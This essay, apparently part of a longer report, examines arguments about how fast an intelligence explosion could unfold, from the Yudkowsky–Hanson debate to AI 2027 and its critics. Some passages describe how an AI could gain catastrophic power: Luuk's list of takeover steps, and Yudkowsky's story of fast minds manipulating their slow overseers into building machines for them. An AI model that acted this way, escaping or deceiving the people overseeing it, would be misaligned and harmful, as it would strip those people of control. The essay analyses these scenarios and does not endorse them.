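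If improving intelligence had steeply diminishing returns, each step in human evolution should have taken much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky observes that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size offers further evidence. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when more efficient ways of thinking evolved, brains could have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, which suggests that extra brain tissue had become more valuable.

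Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if the product of this process also drove it. Natural selection acted on hominid brains from outside, with roughly constant pressure. An AI redesigning itself would get better at the work as it became more intelligent, so progress that was steady under evolution should accelerate sharply. He expected most self-improving systems either to stall or to improve very quickly, with few in between.

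Hanson thought this gave brains too much credit. In his view, the key human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate insights and pass them on. Language made knowledge more precise and easier to carry, and free hands and wide travels gave people more use for it. Culture brings little benefit until a species can transmit enough of it, after which knowledge builds up over generations. A small difference between two kinds of brain could therefore lead to an enormous difference in power without any great advance in how brains work.

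If Hanson is right, the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer is largely knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Developers already train AI on much of that knowledge, so AI may have no similar threshold left to cross. A defender of the analogy can answer that AI systems could accumulate knowledge far better than people do, because developers can copy a trained model with all its skills, while every child has to learn from scratch. Neither argument establishes how much of the human advantage came from better brains and how much from culture, which Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists as one of the questions an analysis has to address.

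Evolution also doesn't show how quickly AI would improve. The step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took millions of years, so anyone who expects AI to make a comparable step in weeks needs a separate argument about the speed of computers. Yudkowsky offered one, noting that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The human record could also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is, because planets where it never evolved have no observers. Yudkowsky called the record only a "light suggestion" of a threshold, and accepted that it might not apply at all to AI that programmers build.

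### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson preferred to compare AI with earlier changes in growth rates. He saw the long history of life and the economy as periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, separated by a few abrupt changes to a faster rate.

| Start of a faster growth mode | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago |
| Humans (foraging) | 2 million years ago |
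| Farming | 10,000 years ago |
| Industry | 200 years ago |

Hanson inferred from this pattern that another change was perhaps overdue. The dates alone show why someone might think so, since the foraging era lasted about 200 times as long as the farming era. If the industrial era were shorter than the farming era by the same ratio, it would have ended after about 50 years.

Hanson expected the next transition to take a few years at most and to leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. The economy currently doubles in roughly fifteen years, so it would be growing 180 to 780 times faster. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, which would take 180 years at today's rate.

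This is explosive by any ordinary standard, but it differs from the explosion Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, in which computers run detailed copies of scanned human brains. Manufacturers could then produce skilled workers as fast as they produce computers. The whole economy would speed up, and no single machine would leave everyone else behind. He pointed out that the gains from each of the last three transitions had spread more evenly than those from the one before, because people could copy farming and industry in a way that chimpanzees could never copy humans. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

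A forecast based on three or four events depends heavily on which events are chosen, as it did with Kurzweil's milestones. Yudkowsky would have chosen different ones, because he thought the events most like self-improving AI were the first molecule that copied itself and the arrival of human intelligence. He thought farming mattered mainly because it led to writing and specialisation, and he doubted that a hundred times as many people meant a hundred times as much useful thinking.

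The series also provides no evidence about what happens when the minds doing the inventing become faster or better, because the same kind of human brain carried out both the farming and the industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky found the forecast suspiciously exact for so little data. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

### Electricity and the slow spread of technology

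The history of particular technologies suggests a much slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They relied on work by the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power had little effect on measured productivity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

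Factory owners gained little from electricity at first. They benefited fully only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required them to reorganise work and change how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to learn by trial and error what worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in the first doesn't remove the delays in the others, especially where mistakes are dangerous and safety rules are strict.

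In 2008, Hanson used the smaller example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team foresaw the future of computing remarkably clearly, and in 1968 it publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

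The spread of electricity is a good guide to how long hospitals, courts and factories may take to reorganise around AI, but a weaker guide to the loop of AI improving AI. That loop could run inside a few companies that write their own software, know their own tools and need no outside permission to use them. AI's rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research work is hard to reconcile with a forty-year delay like electricity's. AI might also help people work out how to reorganise a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

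The comparison still suggests limits on what such a loop could do. New chips, laboratory experiments and power stations all depend on slower processes outside the loop. If AI research needs more of them, the time they take becomes part of the generation time. A company could then have much better AI within a year while most people's work changed little. Someone who expected only one of these outcomes would be surprised by the other.

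### The dispute over method

There are so many possible comparisons that people can choose one that fits what they already believe. Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compares AI with other technologies that have improved exponentially, and Hanson compares it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky also cites an online commenter who compared belief in AI's effects with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Much of the 2008 debate was about how to choose a comparison.

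The case for relying on past examples comes from experiments on planning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. Psychologists call predicting from past cases the outside view. Yudkowsky accepted that this method works for this year's shopping and for software projects that resemble earlier ones. He expected it to fail for something that differs from every past case more than those cases differ from one another.

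Hanson said he wanted to use abstractions rather than rely on mere resemblance. Abstractions are concepts that keep only the details that matter for a purpose. For example, to decide whether it is safe to hold up a hammer in a thunderstorm, a person needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity, but can ignore its colour. For AI, he thought the right concepts came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had tested them against data for decades. Because new concepts are easy to invent, he wanted people to try them on familiar cases, where errors show up, before applying them to the distant future.

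Yudkowsky wanted a model of the causes. He had once asked Kurzweil why a chart of computing power stayed on the same trend even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the power of a human brain. People produced that trend by designing chips. If minds a million times faster took over the work, they would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took eighteen months. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued that an observed pattern, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, can break down when a government changes the policy under which people formed their expectations.

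This is a good reason not to extend a trend past a change in its cause, but, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, it shows only the direction of the effect and not its size. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not that a particular doubling time would halve. In 2013 he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. He also withdrew a remark that economists treat new ideas as coming from outside their models, after Hanson and a commenter pointed him to research on that subject.

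Hanson answered the causal argument by saying that feedback loops are everywhere. More people produce more inventions, and better transport allows more specialisation, which improves transport. Together, these loops usually produce ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps. He compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to arguing in a business plan that sales might well explode because they either stay flat or explode in almost every model. Investors rightly distrust such plans, because very few companies grow that way.

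Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed, and Hanson admitted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. By 2013 he was describing past transitions as a "useful, if weak" starting point. He granted that AI able to redesign minds would be a new factor, but argued that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times.

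Yudkowsky and Hanson each raised an important question that remained open. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested, since Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers went well beyond anything economists had observed. Hanson explained why he had chosen a simple standard model but never gave a general rule. Hanson asked why there should be a long series of powerful insights into how to build minds, close enough together for each to lead quickly to the next. Yudkowsky pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking, which an AI could correct. Hanson answered that seeing a flaw in something doesn't require knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

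The two methods are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Past cases are most useful for judging how often dramatic growth happens and what usually stops it. When the cause of a trend is about to change, a model of that cause is the better guide to whether the trend will change too, but predicting by how much requires measurements. For AI, those would include how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long a round takes, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had them in 2008.

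## Does compressing a century into a decade make the speed easier to grasp?

Even good measurements of the improvement loop would only give a growth rate, which most people find hard to picture. Several writers have therefore translated the rate into familiar spans of time, asking how much history would fit into ten years or how long a fast mind would wait for an answer. The experiment with Swiss students, who judged dates far better than numbers of infections, suggests that this could help. But a compressed history depends on assumptions that are easy to miss when the story is vivid.

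### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, asked readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the decade after 1925. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

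If people also thought, talked and voted ten times faster, the same events would just happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to think, and institutions to work, at close to their ordinary pace. They also suggest imagining that technology takes the full hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

In the compressed century, Calvin Coolidge's full term as US president, from March 1925 to March 1929, would have included the atomic bomb, the transistor, the first satellite and the Cuban missile crisis, and would have ended a few months before the moon landing. Treaties negotiated at the historical pace would have come too late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature almost 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If diplomats had taken as long in the compressed world, they would have finished around 1950, some 15 years after the whole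 century of technology was over. They might have hurried, but to keep up they would have needed to finish in little more than two years.

The 31-hour missile crisis is less convincing, because the real one depended on ships crossing the Atlantic and advisers arguing in a room, and neither would go ten times faster just because laboratories did. If human affairs keep their ordinary pace, crises will last as long as before, but more will happen during each one. A world war that still took six years would begin with the weapons of 1939 and end with those of 1999, unless the atomic bomb, arriving after seven months, ended it sooner. A growth curve doesn't show these deadlines and overlaps.

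The compressed century also hides acceleration, which a curve shows well. Dividing every interval by ten gives a steady pace, whereas an intelligence explosion would speed up as it went. If progress instead started at its ordinary pace in 1925 and that pace doubled about every 23 months, a century would still fit into ten years, but events would fall on very different dates.

| Event | Real date | Steady tenfold pace | Accelerating pace |
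|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | mid-1926 | end of 1929 |
| First atomic test | July 1945 | early 1927 | late 1930 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | late 1928 | mid-1932 |
| Moon landing | July 1969 | mid-1929 | late 1932 |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | late 1934 | late 1934 |

On the accelerating path, the first five years bring only 14 years of progress, which a government might well think it could handle, but the tenth year alone brings 31 years of progress.

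### The traveller who dies of shock

Tim Urban's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Wait But Why, 2015) uses a time machine to illustrate accelerating progress. A man brought from 1750 to 2015 would see cars, video calls and a phone that shows its owner's position on a map, and might, Urban suggests, die of shock. If the man then brought someone from 1500 to 1750, that visitor would be impressed but would survive. To shock someone as badly, he would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, who had never seen a city. The hunter-gatherer would in turn have to go back over 100,000 years, to people without fire or language, to have the same effect.

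Urban calls this much change a Die Progress Unit. He estimates that one unit took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times. After farming began, it took about 12,000 years, and after the industrial revolution, a couple of hundred. Knowledge at Wharton reports that he told the story in a talk to show that progress had gone from linear to exponential. In that version, George Washington is the traveller and Leonardo da Vinci is the visitor who survives.

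Urban's story can't establish that progress has been faster than exponential, because nobody can measure its unit of progress. If each unit adds the same amount of progress, exponential growth is enough to make each one take less time than the last. If each unit multiplies what came before by the same factor, shorter times mean superexponential growth. Urban also chose the dates, and his pattern comes from only two comparisons.

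The traveller conveys how much has changed, but he is a poor guide to how fast the change felt, since he skips all the years in between. Nobody who lived through part of the period from 1750 to 2015 died of shock, because each generation met a few new things at a time. At ten times the average pace of those years, the same change would take about 26 years, so one person would go through all of it within one career.

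### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also describes the AI that would do this work. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At 100 times human speed, a twelve-hour wait for a colleague's reply would feel like fifty days.

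Amodei expects such AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He suggests that perhaps more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries, about one a year, often new tools such as CRISPR gene editing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries. Scientists knew about the natural CRISPR system in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent was the main constraint and that more talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

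Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed. This is because he thinks experiments impose a fixed delay. If a treatment needs five rounds of experiments that take a year each, it takes five years however clever the researchers are. But they could develop thousands of treatments at the same time, so a long enough period could produce an enormous amount of progress that wouldn't be possible in a single year.

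Asking what people would achieve in a century without AI makes a forecast concrete enough to check. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades and concludes that humanity is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would indeed fall to about 13% of its present level in a hundred years. His forecast for lifespans is shakier. He suggests that a doubling to 150 would continue the trend of the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75, but that gain came mainly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods.

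The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he wrote that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints would hold AI back more than Amodei thought. The image of the country also leaves open what its inhabitants would do. In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to warn of its dangers. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century and could exist within one to two years.

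### Fast minds in a slow world

Yudkowsky imagined a far larger difference in speed in a 2008 short story, which Rational Animations adapted as the video *That Alien Message* (2024). In the story, people on an Earth full of Einsteins notice that the stars are flickering in a code. The code contains pictures of another universe, which arrive ten years apart. After a few pictures, the scientists have worked out much of that universe's physics. Its inhabitants, who are running Earth as a simulation, are slow and not very bright. The people of Earth learn to manipulate them and finally trick one into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. All this takes three days in the aliens' universe and half a billion years on Earth.

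In Yudkowsky's story, Earth's people play the part of the AI. This puts the reader among the fast thinkers, for whom the outside world hardly moves, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's sleepy humans show what it would be like to be too slow. But Yudkowsky's people think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, while the speedup in Amodei's scenario is at most 100 times, so the story is no guide to the speeds Amodei has in mind.

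The story also assumes that its scientists can understand another universe from only a few pictures, so they can replace most experiments with thought. Amodei doubts that this works everywhere. He points out that particle physicists already have many clever theories but lack the data to choose between them, and that more intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. A story's author can choose how much a clever mind learns from a little data, but in reality this probably varies a great deal between fields.

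### What would have to speed up

Imagining a century of history compressed into a decade doesn't show that AI will cause such a speedup. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that separately. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year a given model becomes ten times cheaper to run and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI research effort.

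In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or slightly less than double every year. This allows for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for over 300 years of progress. They still consider a century in a decade more likely than not after requiring ten times as much research effort to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

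The allowance for experiments is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that extra thinking can make up for them, but where experiments impose a fixed delay, as Amodei believes they do, no amount of thinking removes it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also argue that even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress overall.

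A century of progress in mathematics and computing alone would be very different from the years 1925 to 2025, which readers are asked to imagine replaying in a decade. Those years also brought penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power. Progress in only mathematics and computing might leave hospitals and roads much as they are, at least for a while, and old institutions may be slow to adopt even the technologies that do arrive.

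Readers also know how the last century turned out, including which inventions mattered and that the missile crisis ended without a nuclear war. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that someone in 1925 who tried hard to prepare for the next hundred years would have missed most of what was coming. The replay may make an accelerated future feel more orderly than it would be, because readers never have to work out what is going on.

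### The gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects rapid change to feel ordinary to the people living through it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had started and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He gave the example that people who had been amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph were soon wondering when it would write a beautiful novel, and wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He asked readers to recall how the idea of near-human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what those years were actually like.

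Altman explained the feeling with a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential growth does look like this from every point. If capability doubles every year, then in any year the level ten years ahead is 1,024 times the present one, and the level ten years back is about a thousandth of it. Under superexponential growth the view changes over time, because each decade brings a larger multiple than the last. In the same post, Altman raises the possibility that AI might do a decade's research in a year or even a month. If that happened, past experience of a smooth curve would offer little reassurance.

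Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that people are used to AI only in the sense that they mostly ignore it. Busy people take a few easy benefits for granted and don't notice how much more the systems can do. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* expressed some sympathy for the gradual view but suggested that Altman may also have wanted to calm an anxious public. The pace isn't gentle for everyone. A November 2025 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM* described professionals struggling to keep up with new papers and models as if on a treadmill.

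### How quickly people get used to AI

The best evidence that people get used to better AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

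Visitors became steadily harder to please. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, so people seem to have raised their standards outside the site as well.

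The models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes at the end of that period, compared with 19.4% at the start. This is close to Altman's prediction that expectations would rise as quickly as capabilities. The effect is stronger than the one proposed in Ganuthula (2025), a theoretical paper arguing that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of AI's abilities and so lags behind them. If so, satisfaction should still have risen, but visitors didn't reject both answers any less often.

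Harder questions could explain part of the change. Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.30 points a month even for easy prompts in English, but their data didn't include the text of the prompts, so they couldn't rule this out completely. They also couldn't tell whether people demanded more or had become better at spotting flaws. The votes end in August 2024. They come from people interested enough in AI to compare models for free, and other people may adapt more slowly.

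Getting used to AI doesn't necessarily make it seem less useful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that relationship-seeking AI appealed to them strongly at first and then somewhat less, while their ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable.

The Arena voters could also still compare answers. Throughout 2024, when they preferred one answer, they chose the stronger model's about as often as before. People may therefore notice little progress when they ask whether today's AI is impressive, but they would probably see it at once if they compared today's answer with one from two years ago.

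Getting used to AI doesn't make treaties or laws quicker to negotiate, so even a calm public could run out of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance looks modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing in advance a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own research and development, published in 2026, measures something slightly different, but it shows that companies can track such a number.

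## How do detailed scenarios change what readers believe?

An agreed trigger would give the public a number to watch, but few people can picture from a number what the world would be like. Detailed scenarios show them by following fictional companies, officials and machines through an intelligence explosion month by month. They can persuade readers who aren't moved by an argument, because people tend to think an event is likely if they can easily imagine it. This is a problem because each added detail can make a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen as told.

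### Imagining an event

The psychologist John Carroll tested the effect in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People rated a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined that candidate's victory, although they had learned nothing new about the election. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had a similar result.

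*Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest thought that event more likely to happen to them. The researchers also went door to door in Tempe, Arizona, where cable television was about to arrive. They described its benefits to some residents and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same benefits. Later, 19.5% of the first group and 47.4% of the second subscribed.

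Each group had only about 40 households, so the true difference could be much smaller, and buying a subscription isn't the same as judging a probability. Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

Detailed scenarios also sway experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported asking specialists to think through several detailed futures for a country, such as Canada staying together or breaking up. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to these incompatible futures added up to well over 100%. Each future had become more believable as they worked on it, but they had not lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate.

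### Adding details

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is logically impossible, and the error is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break.

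People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when they think in numbers of cases. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, about 85% of students thought Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked how many out of 100 such women would fit each description, only about a fifth of participants made the mistake.

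The forecasters' answers also have a kinder interpretation. Each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about the break alone had to think of a cause, and may have guessed too low because none came to mind. If so, the detailed version partly corrected an underestimate. A story about an intelligence explosion could help readers in the same way if they had never thought of how one might happen.

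The arithmetic is harsher for long stories. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

A reader who finds each step of a scenario plausible may conclude that the whole scenario is probable, even though at least one step will fail about nine times in ten.

But the ending can still happen if one of the scenario's steps fails. If each step could happen in two independent ways, each 80% likely, the step would fail only 4% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten would rise to about 66%. A scenario may be meant as one example of many such paths. The claim is then that events will probably reach a similar end, whether or not they follow this route.

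Sceptics can make an event seem too unlikely by splitting it into many steps and underestimating the chance of each. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who survives three stages probably has strengths that help in the fourth, so the later chances should have been higher.

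Luuk's (2026) *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists the steps by which AI could rapidly gain catastrophic power. A superintelligent system has to exist, have the knowledge it needs, turn that knowledge into control over the world, and misuse that control, all within minutes to a couple of weeks. If the AI has a 50% chance of starting with the knowledge, and otherwise a 60% chance of acquiring it quickly, the knowledge step succeeds 80% of the time. Luuk expects this step to fail where the AI would need slow physical experiments, and to be more likely to succeed where everything it needs is digital. Two people who disagree about a fast takeoff can find the step they disagree about more easily in a list than in a smoothly told story.

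### Getting lost in a story

Stories also change how closely people examine claims. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied absorption in a story, which they called transportation. Participants read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, for example that such attacks are common and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

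Most of this evidence was correlational, and people who already feared such attacks might have found the story more absorbing. In the last of the four experiments, with 258 participants, Green and Brock therefore gave some readers instructions that kept them from becoming absorbed. Those readers agreed less with the story's implications. Later research suggests that stories have a modest effect on average. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined dozens of studies and found a correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and the beliefs it favoured, or about 3% of the variation in those beliefs.

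In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

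Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems and found no sign that it does. They measured concern about risks, not expectations about how fast AI will improve. Participants read headlines, which offer little to become absorbed in. A long scenario might have a stronger effect, or it might change what people fear without changing when they expect it to happen.

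### How AI 2027 was written

The most influential scenario of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, wrote it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander turned their draft into a more engaging story.

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. The first ending was a catastrophe in which the United States and China race each other. They later added a more hopeful one, in which the leading company slows down. Both endings start from roughly the same events, so the second shows readers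 a different outcome at nearly the same pace of AI progress.

A scenario written forwards, one step at a time, can move too fast if the writer always picks the most likely continuation. Suppose each step independently has a 40% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking four months, and a 30% chance of taking seven months. One month is the most likely length for every step, so the writer gets through ten steps in ten months. But the average step takes 3.7 months, so ten steps take about three years on average. The chance that all ten take one month each is about 1 in 10,000.

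Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". FutureSearch (2025), which helped to write the accompanying forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the others did. The story had to happen on particular dates, so it couldn't show this disagreement as a range the way a forecast can, and its title made 2027 the date readers remembered.

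### How the story speeds up

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speed-up with a multiplier for algorithmic progress, meaning progress in the methods for training and running AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

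| Date in the story | Multiplier | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | AI assists human programmers |
| January 2027 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4 | AI surpasses the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House takes the explosion seriously |
| September 2027 | 50 | AI surpasses the best human researchers |

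If each multiplier holds until the next one begins, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of algorithmic progress in the first nine months of 2027, and over 40% of it comes in September. Superintelligence arrives in December.

These estimates are more conservative than they look. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because other parts of the work still take time. The multiplier also excludes computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

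In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander considers two bottlenecks that sceptics expect to slow everything down: AI research's need for more computers, and the time an economy needs to build factories and change its rules. In the scenario, OpenBrain largely avoids both as long as it can improve its AI through software alone, so a reader who doubts that software could improve that far has reason to reject the scenario's speed.

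A reader is less likely to remember the multipliers than the human researchers, who go to bed each night and wake up to another week of progress, made mostly by machines. They work ever longer hours because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months. That scene conveys a tenfold speed-up better than the number does, but it would be just as vivid if the number were wrong.

### Readers and critics

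The scenario spread far beyond AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* described it as so viral that it became an event. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, suggested that people could read it either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction meant to persuade them, and recommended reading it both ways.

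Readers took different messages from the scenario. One complaint was that people treated it as a warning about competition with China, when its creators were mainly worried about unsafe AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, read it as claiming that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, although the team had written a hopeful ending and called the story one of many possible futures.

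El Louadi's main objection was that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI in the sixty years since Good's paper. Evidence from 2026 has weakened this argument, since AI now measurably speeds up AI research, though people still direct the work. El Louadi also saw diminishing returns on a general knowledge test, where AI's yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as AI approaches that limit.

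The blogger titotal made a more technical criticism in June 2025, aimed at the model that the team had used to predict when AI would surpass human programmers. In one version of that model, the time horizon of AI keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, all the doublings together take

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months,

after which the curve is vertical. On such a curve, the starting point makes surprisingly little difference. AI that has to improve a thousandfold, or ten doublings, gets there in 33 months, and AI that has to improve a millionfold gets there in 44. If every doubling took five months, the two would take 50 and 100 months. The early date therefore came largely from the assumption that doublings would get shorter, and titotal found little support for it.

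Other critics added that the model expressed what its makers already believed, so it gave nobody else a new reason to expect an explosion soon. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replied that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives, such as whether to go to law school. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't show that this one was better than a simpler one. The team accepted part of the criticism, and its changes to the model in July 2025 moved the median date later by about a year and a half.

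### The record up to August 2026

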